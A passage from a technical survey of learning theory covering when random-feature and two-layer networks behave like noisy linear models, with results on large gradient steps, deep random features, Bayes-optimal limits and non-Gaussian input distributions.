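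Moniri and colleagues tested this with ReLU features, d = 300, p = 500 and n = 1,000. One target was u = ξ·x plus label noise of variance 1. The other was u + (u² − 1)/√2 with no noise. The quadratic part also has variance 1, so the two targets had the same linear part and the same total variance. Their errors fell together as the step size η grew, then separated once η passed n^(1/4), or about 5.6, because only the second target has a quadratic part to learn. The next threshold, n^(1/3), is 10 at this size, so the thresholds are close together and their effects are hard to tell apart in a simulation. Moniri and colleagues also warn that convergence to the limit can be slow.

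### Steps as long as the rows themselves

When η is of order √p, each row moves by a distance comparable to its own length. Write κ for the projection of the input on the direction of b. Feature j is then close to

σ(wⱼ·x + sⱼκ),

where wⱼ is the row before the step and the shift sⱼ is proportional to aⱼ. For a fixed value of κ, this is an ordinary random feature with a shifted activation. The shifted activation has its own mean, linear coefficient and remainder, and all three vary with κ. The surrogate is therefore a different noisy linear model for each κ, which makes it a case of the conditional Gaussian model from the previous section.

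The mean of the shifted activation, E[σ(G + sκ)], is a nonlinear function of the input. Every feature contains a version of it, so a weighted sum can easily extract it. For the erf activation, the mean is erf(sκ/√3). A shift of s = √3 cancels the √3 in the denominator, so the model can learn a target erf(ξ·x).

Ba and colleagues use this to bound the error after one large step. For a bounded activation, a suitable penalty and large enough n/d, the error is at most 10τ plus terms that shrink as n/d grows. Here τ is the smallest mean squared difference between the target and E[σ(G + sκ)] over all shifts s. When the activation and the target are both erf, τ is zero and the error is of order d/n, while the best linear predictor can't get below 0.040. When both are tanh, Ba and colleagues prove that the error falls below 0.027, the lowest a linear predictor can reach. The constant in front of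 √p does not matter, because the aⱼ are random and some rows still receive the right shift. For a badly matched activation and target, 10τ can exceed the lowest linear error, and the bound then doesn't show an improvement over linear prediction.

Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) derive the exact error for steps of this size in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*. They replace the trained matrix W with a random matrix plus a single spike, which ignores any finer structure that the gradient leaves in the rest of W. They then use the replica method to reduce the test error to equations for a few overlaps. Neither step is fully proved, though the conditional equivalence they adapt is a theorem.

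The result agreed closely with experiments on real two-layer networks at d = 2,000, using tanh activations and either a tanh or a sine target, for every size of the first batch. On the sine target, the network's error could fall below the linear floor of 0.064 after the gradient step, but stayed well above it without the step.

Cui and colleagues start with all the aⱼ equal, so every row gets the same shift. As a result, even if b lines up perfectly with ξ, the predictions along κ can only combine two functions, μ0(κ) and κμ1(κ), where μ0 is the mean of the shifted activation and μ1 is its linear coefficient. For tanh features, the sine is not such a combination, so some error remains whatever the penalty. If the aⱼ take V different values, there are generally 2V functions to combine. Random initial output weights are therefore useful, even though the ridge regression later replaces them.

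### Spread in the inputs acts like a larger step

The effect of a spike in W can also be described as a change to the inputs. In *How does feature learning reshape the function space?*, Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) show that after the step, the features' kernel, averaged over the weight vectors, is close to the original kernel applied to inputs stretched along ξ. In Ba and colleagues' scaling, the theorem covers step sizes η from order one to just below √p, and the extra variance along ξ grows like η².

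The earlier eigenvalue count also works for the n × n kernel matrix. Raising the matrix's stretched part to the k-th power gives an eigenvalue of order η²ᵏd¹⁻ᵏ, so the thresholds are the same. Lobo and colleagues average over first batches, which is the only reason the stretch lies exactly along ξ. For a single batch, it lies along b.

Demir and Doğan show that spikes in the inputs can make the linear surrogate fail even if W stays random. Their second paper, *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025), combines this effect with that of training W. The inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians, each with a few directions of large variance. The outcome depends on the product of the step size η and the largest eigenvalue of the input covariance. They write this product as dᵝ and scale η so that, for isotropic inputs, β = 1 is the large step of order √p.

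Demir and Doğan's surrogate replaces the activation with a polynomial plus Gaussian noise. Degree one is enough for β below 1/2, degree two up to 2/3 and degree three up to 3/4, though a lower degree sometimes works. For example, with isotropic inputs, β = 0.7 corresponds to a step of order d^0.2 in Ba and colleagues' scaling. Their theorem uses a cubic there, but a linear surrogate gives the right limit because the step is below the d^(1/4) threshold.

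At β = 1 their polynomial theorem no longer applies, but a separate theorem still gives a Gaussian surrogate, conditional on both the mixture component and the informative projections. A polynomial of degree four was accurate even for β close to 1 in simulations with 1,000 input dimensions and 1,000 examples. It also came close on clothing images from a generative network, after the images were preprocessed to fit the assumptions. For a fixed product of input variance and step size, the error was lower with a larger variance and a smaller step size than with the reverse.

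### Which directions can a step find?

Even when the target depends on several directions of the input, b converges to the single vector E[yx] as n/d grows. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) prove in *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* that one large step with n of order d can learn only this direction. They also prove the conditional equivalence that Cui and colleagues adapt. For any fixed κ, the model can only fit linear functions of the input in the directions perpendicular to the learned one.

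Two targets show the difference:

- For x₁ + x₁x₂, the step finds the x₁ direction. With x₁ known, the target is linear in x₂, so the readout can fit the product as well.
- For x₁ + x₂x₃, the step finds the same direction, but x₂x₃ is not linear when x₁ is known. Its variance of 1 remains as error.

In simulations at d = 256, one step gave a much lower error than random features on the first target and no real improvement on the second. The activation and the width also matter. An odd activation makes the network an odd function of x, so it could not fit x₁x₂ at all. A network whose width stays fixed while d grows can only fit functions of the direction it has learned, so it needs a second step to fit x₁ + x₁x₂.

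With more data, the first step can also learn more directions. Dandi and colleagues define the leap index of a target as the lowest positive degree in its Hermite expansion. One step needs about d^ℓ examples to learn anything about a target with leap index ℓ, and at least order d² examples to learn several directions at once.

Taking several steps, each with a fresh batch of order d samples, requires less data for some targets. Consider x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂². The first step learns the direction x₁ + x₂ from the linear part. The quadratic part equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), so once x₁ + x₂ is known, the target is linear in x₁ − x₂ and the second step learns that direction. If the target is instead x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², the quadratic part is half of (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)². Given x₁ + x₂, the target then doesn't depend on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and no fixed number of such steps finds the second direction.

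### When the first steps find nothing

Ordinary training reuses the same examples at every step, and this changes which targets are difficult. For example, the label He₃(u), with u = ξ·x, has leap index three, so a single step needs about d³ examples. But the sign of this label has a covariance of about −0.44 with u. After one step on a batch, each neuron's output on example i contains a term proportional to yᵢ, because b contains yᵢxᵢ/n and ‖xᵢ‖²/n is about d/n. The second gradient on the same batch therefore weights the examples by a nonlinear function of their labels, which can reveal the direction ξ.

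Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, call a direction hard if no such weighting helps. For a single-index target this means that E[u | y] = 0, which holds whenever the target is an even function of u. They study networks of fixed width trained on n examples, with n/d fixed. Earlier work had shown that, under conditions on the network and the step size, gradient descent learns the easy directions in a constant number of steps. Montanari and Wang prove that the weights are still nearly perpendicular to the hard directions after any constant number of steps.

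Learning a hard direction then depends on the curvature of the training loss. If n/d is above a threshold, the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is partly aligned with the hard direction, so the loss can decrease in that direction. For the label u² and a single neuron with the GeLU activation (a smooth relative of the ReLU), the threshold is n/d ≈ 6.0, whereas the best known efficient algorithm needs only n/d = 1/2. In 60 trials at each of several dimensions up to d = 4,000, the success rate of gradient descent rose at values of n/d close to the predicted threshold.

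Above the threshold, the neuron can take a long time to find the direction. In a run with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its starting value. Much later, the neuron found the direction and the test loss dropped, a pattern known as grokking.

These networks are too narrow for the usual Gaussian equivalence, so the result gives no error formula for a linear surrogate. It does show that a first layer can train for a while without learning anything about the target's direction. Montanari and Wang's theorem locates the negative eigenvalue after a constant number of steps. A heuristic argument, supported by the simulations, suggests that this eigenvalue governs the escape, which happens much later, after a number of steps that grows like log d.

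## Does it hold for deep networks and for network-generated labels?

Extra layers do not break the equivalence as long as their weights stay random. A deep random features model sends the input through several fixed random layers,

φ₁ = σ(W₁x), φ₂ = σ(W₂φ₁), and so on,

and fits a readout to the last one. The entries of each weight matrix have variance one over the width of the layer below. All the widths grow in proportion to n and d.

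### Noise at every layer

Take an odd activation, so that μ0 = 0. The first layer is an ordinary random features model, which the noisy linear model replaces with μ1W₁x + μ★z₁. The same replacement works for the second layer, with one change. Each second-layer neuron receives a weighted sum of many first-layer features. This sum is close to Gaussian, but its variance is r = E[σ(G)²], not 1. The coefficients therefore have to describe σ at that scale:

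μ1(r) = E[Gσ(√r G)]/√r and μ★(r)² = E[σ(√r G)²] − r μ1(r)².

Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, apply this rule layer by layer. The second layer then matches

μ1(r)W₂(μ1W₁x + μ★z₁) + μ★(r)z₂,

which is still linear in x. The first layer's noise passes through W₂, and the second layer adds its own.

The activation erf makes a good example because all of these averages have closed forms.

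| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of a neuron's input, r | 1 | 0.465 |
| μ1(r)² | 0.424 | 0.660 |
| μ★(r)² | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| Variance of a feature | 0.465 | 0.320 |

The linear part of a second-layer feature has variance 0.424 × 0.660 ≈ 0.280, and the noise has variance 0.660 × 0.040 + 0.013 ≈ 0.040. Together they give the feature's total variance, 0.320. The noise is about as large as it was after one layer, but the linear part has shrunk, so its share of the variance falls from 91% to 88%. If the layers are very wide, the built-in ridge penalty κ, which is the ratio of the noise variance to the linear part's variance, rises from 0.095 to 0.142.

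A nonlinear layer can be replaced by a noisy linear one beyond the first layer, even though the second layer's inputs are not Gaussian vectors, because the argument mostly needs different examples to be nearly perpendicular. Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models*, call a data set regular if its examples have this property and no direction in the data is too strong. They prove that a random layer with an odd activation turns one regular data set into another, so the argument can be repeated at the next layer.

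### What is proved and what is conjectured

Schröder and colleagues prove the equivalence for ridge regression when the labels are a weighted sum of the model's own last-layer features plus noise. The student therefore shares the teacher's hidden layers and learns only the readout. If the activations are also Lipschitz and have mean zero at every layer, the test error converges to that of ridge regression on Gaussian features with the same covariance.

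They only conjecture the equivalence for general convex losses and for teachers whose layers differ from the student's. Their derivation of the feature covariance formula, which gives the noisy linear network, is also heuristic. The numerical support is strong, though. In their tests of ridge and logistic regression on students with two hidden layers, at d = 500 and d = 1,200, the errors followed the predicted curves.

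Bosch and colleagues prove a more general result for the training error, covering smooth convex losses and any smooth, strongly convex penalty. Their proof swaps features one at a time, whereas Hu and Lu swapped examples. For the test error, they also need the squared loss and labels that are linear in the last-layer features.

At every width in their tanh simulations with n = 1.5d, two random layers gave a lower test error than one. This is weak evidence that depth helps, because they built the labels from each network's own last layer, so the two networks were probably learning different targets. On a common target with isotropic inputs, neither a shallow nor a deep random features model can beat the best ridge regression on the raw inputs.

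Depth can change the shape of the error curve, however. Schröder and colleagues fitted students with one to six layers of width 4d, using a small fixed penalty, and found that the test error can peak twice as n grows. At n = d the model has just enough examples to fit the linear part of the features, and the noise lowers the peak by acting as a penalty. At n = p the model uses the noise to fit the labels, so more noise raises the peak. With tanh, the total noise falls with depth, which shrinks the peak at n = p. With a linear function clipped at ±2.2, the noise grows with depth, which shrinks the peak at n = d.

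### When the teacher is a wide network

So far, most targets have depended on one direction of the input or a few. Suppose instead that the teacher is itself a wide random network,

y = a·σ(W★x)/√k,

possibly with more layers and some label noise. Its width k is proportional to d, and all its weights are Gaussian. The teacher has about kd unknown weights, which is of order d², while the student sees only n examples.

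The natural benchmark is Bayes-optimal learning, in which the learner knows the teacher's architecture, activation, noise level and weight distribution, but not the weights themselves. The learner weighs every possible set of weights by how well it explains the training labels, which gives the posterior distribution, and predicts with the posterior average. No other predictor has a lower mean squared error, averaged over random teachers, so the Bayes-optimal error is a lower bound for every method. Computing the posterior average is usually impractical, since it means averaging over d² weights, but theorists can still calculate its error.

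*Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala, 2023) did this for n proportional to d, using the replica method. The calculation depends on how several networks drawn from the posterior respond to the same fresh input. Gaussian equivalence covers random weights, but posterior weights depend on the data. Bayes' rule removes much of this difficulty, because a network drawn from the posterior has the same overall statistics as the teacher, so its weights also look Gaussian. Cui and colleagues also conjecture that no neuron in a network drawn from the posterior lines up with any teacher neuron. Two such networks then share only the linear part of their outputs, and their nonlinear parts behave like independent noise.

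The Bayes-optimal error comes out the same as for a noisy linear teacher,

y = √ρ ξ·x + √ε G,

where ξ is a random direction and G is fresh noise. The constants follow from the layer-by-layer rule. For a teacher with two hidden erf layers and no label noise, ρ = 0.280 and ε = 0.040, the numbers worked out above. With three examples per input dimension, the lowest possible error is about 0.058. With more it falls towards 0.040 but no further, as long as n stays proportional to d.

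Ridge regression on the raw inputs reaches this limit if the penalty κ equals ε/ρ, which is 0.142 in the example. Kernel ridge regression reaches it too. A very wide random features model with the teacher's own two-layer architecture has a built-in penalty of exactly 0.142, so it needs no explicit penalty. A kernel built from sign features penalises too strongly, so the best explicit penalty in one of Cui and colleagues' examples was negative, at about −0.24. Random features of finite width do worse than the optimum.

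Networks of width 1,500 trained end to end on teachers of width 700, with d = 500, did not beat the limit either. For classification, logistic regression came within about 10⁻⁴ of the optimum but did not reach it.

### A limit on one method and a limit on every method

The ceiling in the opening section looks similar, but it applied only to random features. Compare two targets with the activation erf, each with a best linear error of 0.040. When the target is a single neuron, erf(ξ·x), one large gradient step with n of order d can beat this error, because there are only d unknown numbers to find. When the target is a wide one-layer network of k random erf neurons, no method can beat it with n of order d. The two targets are equally nonlinear, but the network has of order d² unknowns, and the examples carry far too little information to determine them.

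The claim about every method is now a theorem for many regression problems. After a proof for one hidden layer in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (2023), Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, proved it for any fixed depth. They work with the mutual information between the training set and the teacher's weights, which measures how much the labels reveal about the weights. The proof gradually replaces the last hidden layer with a noisy linear one and shows that this information barely changes. Repeating the step removes all the hidden layers. The change in information per example is at most of order

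(1 + √(n/m) + n/m)/√m,

where m is the smallest layer width, counting the input as a layer. The optimal test errors of the two problems then have the same limit. The theorem assumes Gaussian weights and smooth odd activations, so it does not cover the ReLU.

The theorem equates the best possible errors on two learning problems. Camilli and colleagues point out that the learners in these problems see different data sets, one labelled by the network and the other by the noisy linear teacher. The theorem therefore does not show that a linear method fitted to the network's own labels achieves the optimum. Cui and colleagues obtained that result separately, by heuristic methods.

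The bound goes to zero as long as n is much smaller than m^(3/2), which is somewhat beyond the proportional regime. With m = 10,000, that means far fewer than a million examples. The replica calculations suggest that the equivalence with a linear model lasts until n is of order d², which is 100 million if d is also 10,000.

### The quadratic part comes first

When the number of examples n is of order d², it is comparable to the number of weights, and a nonlinear method can finally do better. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved the case σ(u) = u². The output is then xᵀSx, where S is proportional to W★ᵀW★, so the labels are linear in S, and the learner has to find this d × d matrix of rank at most k.

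Without noise, the optimal error drops to zero at

n/d² = κ − κ²/2 if κ ≤ 1, and 1/2 if κ ≥ 1,

where κ now stands for the teacher's width ratio k/d. This is what counting unknowns would suggest. For d = 100 and k = 50 the threshold is about 3,750 examples, although the teacher has 5,000 weights. The difference arises because rotating the neurons among themselves leaves S, and so every label, unchanged. For the same reason, no amount of data can reveal the individual neurons of this teacher.

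The GAMP-RIE algorithm alternates between estimating S from the labels and denoising the eigenvalues of the estimate, and it reaches the optimal error in the large-size limit. Gradient descent from a random start, on noiseless labels, ended with about twice the optimal error. Averaging its predictions over many starts brought the error very close to the optimum. We would expect the factor of two if each run ended at a random draw from the posterior, since such a draw is as far from the posterior average as the teacher is. It is not known why gradient descent would sample the posterior.

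### Then the individual neurons

Other activations also have cubic and higher parts. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies these with the replica method and finds two phases. With fewer examples, the optimal learner has already learned the linear part of the teacher, learns the quadratic part gradually, and treats everything above degree two as noise. The error in this phase does not depend on whether the hidden weights are Gaussian or ±1. Above a threshold number of examples, the learner aligns with individual teacher neurons, which the paper calls specialisation, and the error drops suddenly. If the activation is odd, there is no quadratic part to learn, so the error stays flat until the drop.

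For ReLU neurons with Gaussian weights, k = d/2 and label noise of variance 0.1, the threshold is n/d² ≈ 5.54. At d = 150, the size used in the simulations, this is about 125,000 examples for 11,250 hidden weights. A cubic function of 150 variables has about 570,000 coefficients, so there are too few examples to learn the cubic part one coefficient at a time, as a kernel method would have to. But the 11,250 weights determine all of these coefficients, so a learner that finds the neurons also learns the cubic and higher parts.

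Finding the specialised solution may be very slow. When Barbier and colleagues started their samplers at random, they got stuck in the worse solution or took a time that grew exponentially with d. The specialised phase was confirmed only by runs that started close to the teacher. The evidence is clearest when the teacher's readout weights take discrete values, and it was inconclusive for Gaussian ones. An extended version of GAMP-RIE runs quickly but follows only the quadratic phase. So in some cases the data seem to determine more than any known fast algorithm can find.

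Cui and colleagues had seen a more encouraging result in a small experiment with a ReLU teacher, Gaussian readout weights, d = 30 and k = 20. With n of order d², an ordinary trained network reached an error of about 10⁻⁵, while kernel regression, limited to the quadratic part, had an error about a thousand times larger. At d = 30 even an exponential amount of computation can be feasible, so the experiment doesn't settle the question for large networks.

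*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to several hidden layers. The layers nearest the input specialise first, and deeper layers need more data to do so. Within a layer, neurons with larger readout weights specialise earlier.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, made this ordering precise for one hidden layer, activations with no quadratic part, and n much larger than d. Their non-rigorous argument isolates one neuron at a time and counts everything not yet learned as noise. Neuron i becomes learnable when

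(n/d) vᵢ²/(Δ + ε)

exceeds a constant that depends on the activation. Here vᵢ is the neuron's readout weight, Δ is the label noise and ε is the current optimal error. Each neuron crosses the threshold with a jump, so the error falls in steps.

If the readout weights decay like 1/i, the number of learnable neurons grows like √(n/d). The optimal error is of order d/n per learnable neuron, or √(d/n) in total. Once every neuron is learnable, the error falls like 1/n. These predictions matched simulations at d = 200 and k = 100, although the samplers again started with the learnable neurons at their true values. Networks trained with Adam showed nearly the same rates when their width was close to the number of learnable neurons. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher did better than one of equal width, because the extra neurons only fitted noise.

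## Which input distributions break the equivalence?

Most of the theorems so far assume isotropic inputs. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and they often form clusters. Either property can break the equivalence, even when n, p and d are proportional and the first layer stays random. A direction of large variance can make the nonlinear part of the features informative about the label. Clusters and other non-Gaussian structure can make the score non-Gaussian, even for a linear model fitted directly to the inputs.

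### One strong direction

Demir and Doğan study Gaussian inputs with a single spike of size S in their covariance:

x ~ N(0, I + Sγγᵀ), y = f(ξ·x/√(1 + Sα²)), α = γ·ξ.

The inputs have variance 1 + S along the unit vector γ, instead of 1. The unit vector ξ is the teacher's direction, and α measures how well γ and ξ line up. The square root scales the teacher's signal to have variance 1. The entries of W have variance 1/(d + S), so each projection wⱼ·x also has variance close to 1.

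The outcome depends on the correlation between wⱼ·x and the teacher's signal,

ηⱼ = wⱼ·(ξ + Sαγ)/√(1 + Sα²).

The Hermite series that gave the covariance of two features also gives the covariance of feature j with the label, Σₖ μₖfₖηⱼᵏ, where the fₖ are the Hermite coefficients of f. For isotropic inputs, ηⱼ is of order 1/√d, or about 0.05 at d = 400, and only the linear term matters. With S = √d = 20 and α = 1, ηⱼ is typically about 0.22, which makes the quadratic term about 20 times larger than in the isotropic case.

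Let η be the largest |ηⱼ|. Demir and Doğan prove that if η is at most of order d^(−1/l), the random features model has the same errors as a noisy polynomial model that keeps the activation's terms up to degree l − 1 and replaces the rest with Gaussian noise. For l = 2 this is the noisy linear model, so their boundary for the linear regime is η ~ d^(−1/2). If γ and ξ are unrelated, α is about 1/√d, and the noisy linear model is correct for every spike the theorem covers.

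Demir and Doğan point out that the boundary is only a sufficient condition, and a direct calculation puts the change at a larger spike. The quadratic covariances μ2f2ηⱼ² form a vector whose squared length is proportional to Σηⱼ⁴, which is of order dη⁴. This length vanishes as d grows unless η is at least of order d^(−1/4). When α = 1, η² is about S/d, so the quadratic part starts to matter when S is of order √d. At d = p = 400, Σηⱼ⁴ is about 3 with S = 20 and about 0.0075 without a spike. This agrees with the threshold for a trained first layer, where the quadratic term starts to matter at a step size of p^(1/4) and the step acts like extra input variance of order the step size squared.

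The proof requires S to grow more slowly than √d, and in that range the noisy linear model is still correct in the limit. The evidence for a nonlinear regime comes from simulations at S = √d and beyond.

Those simulations used d = 400 and n = 500, with results averaged over 50 runs. With S = √d and α of order 1/√d, the noisy linear model matched the random features model for every activation. With α = 1, its accuracy depended on both the activation and the teacher, because a term of degree k contributes only if μₖ and fₖ are both nonzero. The noisy linear model was accurate when the teacher was ReLU and the features were tanh, or the reverse, since ReLU has no cubic coefficient and tanh has no quadratic one. It was inaccurate when both were ReLU or both were tanh. The noisy polynomial model was accurate in all these cases. The cubic effect should fade as d grows, because Σηⱼ⁶ is of order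 1/√d when S = √d.

Demir and Doğan also tuned the best linear and the best cubic activation numerically and compared their errors. With S = √d, the two errors were nearly the same up to α = 0.3, separated gradually up to 0.6, and differed clearly beyond that. With α = 1 and S = d^β, they separated at about β = 0.4. A nonlinear activation does not always help when the spike is large, though. At intermediate sample sizes, the ReLU's double descent peak raised its error above that of the best linear activation.

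They then classified CIFAR-10 images as airplanes or automobiles, with p = d = 3,072 and n = 4,000. To control the correlation between inputs and labels, they interpolated between the true labels and random ones. The noisy polynomial model's error stayed close to the random features model's at every level of correlation, while the noisy linear model's error moved further from it as the correlation grew. After they added Gaussian noise to the images, the linear model was accurate at weak correlation but still failed at strong correlation. This experiment supports the mechanism but not the exact boundary, since images have many strong directions and are not Gaussian.

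### When one Gaussian can replace several clusters

Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, fit a linear readout directly to inputs drawn from a fixed number of Gaussian clusters, with labels from a single-index teacher. Replacing the clusters with a single Gaussian gives the same errors if the clusters share one covariance matrix, the teacher's direction is nearly perpendicular to all the cluster centres, the loss and the labelling rule treat positive and negative values alike, and the penalty is a ridge. A randomly drawn teacher direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed set of centres, so the labels barely depend on which cluster an input comes from. They derive the formulas with the replica method and expect an existing proof for a similar problem to carry over, but do not write it out.

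The shared covariance does not matter either if the fit has no penalty and the minimiser is unique. An unpenalised fit makes the same predictions in any coordinate system, so stretching the inputs changes nothing if the teacher's signal keeps the same variance. The data therefore also stop being linearly separable at the same threshold as for isotropic Gaussian inputs.

If the teacher's direction correlates with the cluster centres, the errors can differ from those for Gaussian inputs. Pesce and colleagues solve ridge regression with a linear teacher and two clusters, centred at c and −c, each with identity covariance. The error is the one for isotropic Gaussian inputs multiplied by 1 − π²A, where π is the overlap between the teacher and c, and A depends on n/d, the penalty, the noise and the length of c.

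The simulations used n/d = 1.2 and λ = 0.7, for which the effective penalty s from the ridge regression section is 1. Suppose c and the teacher both have length one, and the teacher is noiseless and points along c. In a direction of variance 1, the contribution to the error is (s/(1 + s))² = 1/4, before a factor common to both models. Separating the clusters raises the variance along c to 2, and the contribution becomes 2(s/(2 + s))² = 2/9, which is 11% lower. If the teacher's correlation with c is 0.3, the difference is 1%.

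This effect, which Pesce and colleagues call a breakdown of universality, arises because their Gaussian model has identity covariance and so leaves out the spread between the clusters. A single Gaussian with the mixture's total covariance, I + ccᵀ, gives exactly their correction factor, since ridge regression on a linear target uses only second moments. For the logistic loss, matching the total covariance is not enough in general, because c·x is not Gaussian. Their simulations with this loss at d = 500 also differed from the isotropic prediction.

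Clusters with different covariances cause a more serious failure, which affects even the squared loss. Suppose half the inputs have covariance 0.2I and half have 1.8I, so the average is I. The teacher is linear with label noise of variance τ², and the fit is unpenalised least squares with n = 2d. The training error is τ²/2 whatever the inputs are, because the fit absorbs d of the n dimensions of the noise. Pesce and colleagues prove the same formula, τ²(1 − d/n), for general mixtures under their conditions on the teacher.

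The test error is τ²(1 + (d/n)m), where m solves

1/m = E[a/(1 + (d/n)am)]

and a is the variance of the input's cluster. For Gaussian inputs with a = 1 this gives m = 2 and a test error of 2τ². For the mixture it gives m = 10/3 and a test error of about 2.67τ². The squared loss does not help here because the inputs no longer have nearly equal lengths. The short inputs constrain the fit less, but their labels are just as noisy.

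### Matching each cluster separately

For clustered inputs, the natural surrogate is a Gaussian mixture that matches each cluster's mean and covariance. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) proves that this surrogate gives the same training error if, within every cluster, the scores are nearly Gaussian for every readout in the allowed set. This condition is pointwise normality applied to each cluster. The test errors also match under a differentiability condition like the one in Hu and Lu's proof. The loss need not be convex, and the label may depend on the cluster, so the result covers ordinary classification tasks where the cluster is the class.

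The condition holds for random features of a Gaussian mixture, with a smooth activation of mean zero. A cluster centre c shifts the input of neuron j by wⱼ·c, so within a cluster each neuron has a slightly different activation, σ(u + wⱼ·c). The cluster's covariance can be absorbed into the weights. Existing central limit theorems still hold when the activations vary from neuron to neuron, and the rest of the proof controls the effect of the shifts. The centres and covariances must stay bounded as d grows, which rules out a spike of size √d.

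Dandi and colleagues trained a conditional generative network, which produces images of a requested class, on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. They passed the generated images through 1,176 random tanh features and used ridge and logistic regression to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. A mixture of ten Gaussians with matching means and covariances gave very similar training and test errors. No theorem guaranteed this, because the network's weights were trained rather than random.

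### When class means and covariances are not enough

Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, describe data for which even the class-by-class surrogate fails. An input is a sum of d independent factors,

x = Σₖ (ysₖ + eₖ)vₖ,

where y = ±1 is the class, the vₖ are fixed vectors and the eₖ are symmetric random variables with variance one. Only a fixed number of factors are informative, meaning that sₖ > 0. The rest are noise. A linear classifier fits these inputs directly.

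With one informative factor, the score of a new input is close to

ψ(ys₁ + e₁) + vZ,

where Z is an independent standard Gaussian and ψ and v are constants. The noise factors enter through a sum of many small terms, so their distributions do not matter. But the classifier has to put a large weight on the informative factor, and e₁ then keeps its own distribution in the score. Mai and Liao conclude that the training and test errors match those of the Gaussian mixture if and only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class.

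An example with s₁ = √2, perpendicular vₖ of length one and unpenalised least squares shows the size of the effect. Let e₁ be a fair coin flip, +1 or −1. The factor's own value then always has the sign of the class, whereas its Gaussian replacement has the wrong sign 7.9% of the time. The fit adds noise with v²/ψ² = 1.5/(n/d − 1), which gives these classification errors:

| n/d | Coin-flip factor | Gaussian factor |
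|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| 7 | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 8.5% |

The Gaussian surrogate underestimates the generalisation error with little data and overestimates it with a lot. The predicted and true errors are equal near n = 7d, so the "only if" part of the result has accidental exceptions.

The loss determines whether replacing the real training data with the Gaussian mixture changes the classifier. With the squared loss, the constants ψ and v depend only on means and variances, so both training sets give classifiers with the same accuracy on any test set. The errors differ only because the test inputs do. With other losses, the classifiers differ too. In simulations with d = 200 and a coin-flip factor, the two classifiers' score histograms were indistinguishable for the squared loss and very different for the squared hinge loss.

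The squared loss therefore cannot adapt to the non-Gaussian shape of the data. Theorists had proved that it is the best loss for Gaussian mixtures in this regime, but Mai and Liao found that this does not hold for factor mixtures. With n = 800 and d = 200, logistic regression did no better than least squares with the best penalty on a Gaussian mixture, but it was more accurate when one informative factor instead took two values with equal probability.

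### Three meanings of universality

Yaakoubi and colleagues organise these cases by separating three claims that authors often call by one name:

- **Performance universality:** the errors stay the same when Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replace the real ones.
- **Score universality:** the score of a fresh input is nearly Gaussian.
- **Minimiser universality:** the fitted readout, as it varies from one training set to another, is nearly Gaussian.

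They write the score as m·x + vZ, where m is the average readout over training sets and vZ is independent Gaussian noise. In Mai and Liao's example, m points along the informative factor, so m·x keeps that factor's distribution. If the inputs are a structured part plus independent Gaussian noise, only the structured part can make the score non-Gaussian. The direction of m also depends on the noise covariance. For two clusters with centres ±c and ridge penalty λ, m is proportional to (λI + νC)⁻¹c, where C is the covariance within a cluster and ν is a constant, so the fit gives less weight to noisier directions.

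The loss enters their equations through the average of the same one-dimensional minimisation as in the replica method. For the squared loss, that average depends only on second moments, but for other losses it depends on the whole joint distribution of y and m·x.

In an experiment with 30 two-peaked inputs, performance universality held under the squared loss even though score universality did not, but performance universality failed once the loss included some absolute loss. A sum of 30 equally weighted two-peaked variables would be close to Gaussian, so the teacher presumably put much of its weight on a few inputs.

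The theory's equations for m and v rely on the conjectured extension of the min-max theorem and on the stability of the resulting solution. The formula for the score also assumes minimiser universality. The ridge result relies on the conjectured extension too, but Yaakoubi and colleagues support it with a separate random matrix calculation that gives the same formula for centred inputs. Their smoothness assumptions exclude the absolute loss used in their experiment, because it has a kink.

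### A score formula with a proof

Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, proved a related formula without the conjecture and without assuming minimiser universality. They assume that the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality,

Var F(x, y) ≤ C·E‖∇F(x, y)‖²,

for all smooth functions F and a constant C that does not depend on the dimension. (For class labels, differences between labels replace the derivative.) The features may depend on one another and need not be Gaussian.

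The inequality excludes several of the troublesome cases above. Taking F(x) = ‖x‖ shows that the variance of an input's length must stay bounded. In the mixture with covariances 0.2I and 1.8I, that variance is about 0.2d, which is unbounded as d grows. A coin-flip factor also violates the inequality, because a smooth function can be flat at +1 and −1 and still take different values there. The inequality holds if two narrow Gaussian peaks replace the coin flip.

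The theorem also covers the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them exactly to zero. The proof replaces the n training examples with a single Gaussian vector G that has the same second-moment matrix Σ as the inputs. The surrogate readout minimises

ρ(θ) + (ν/2)θᵀΣθ + (βG − a)·θ,

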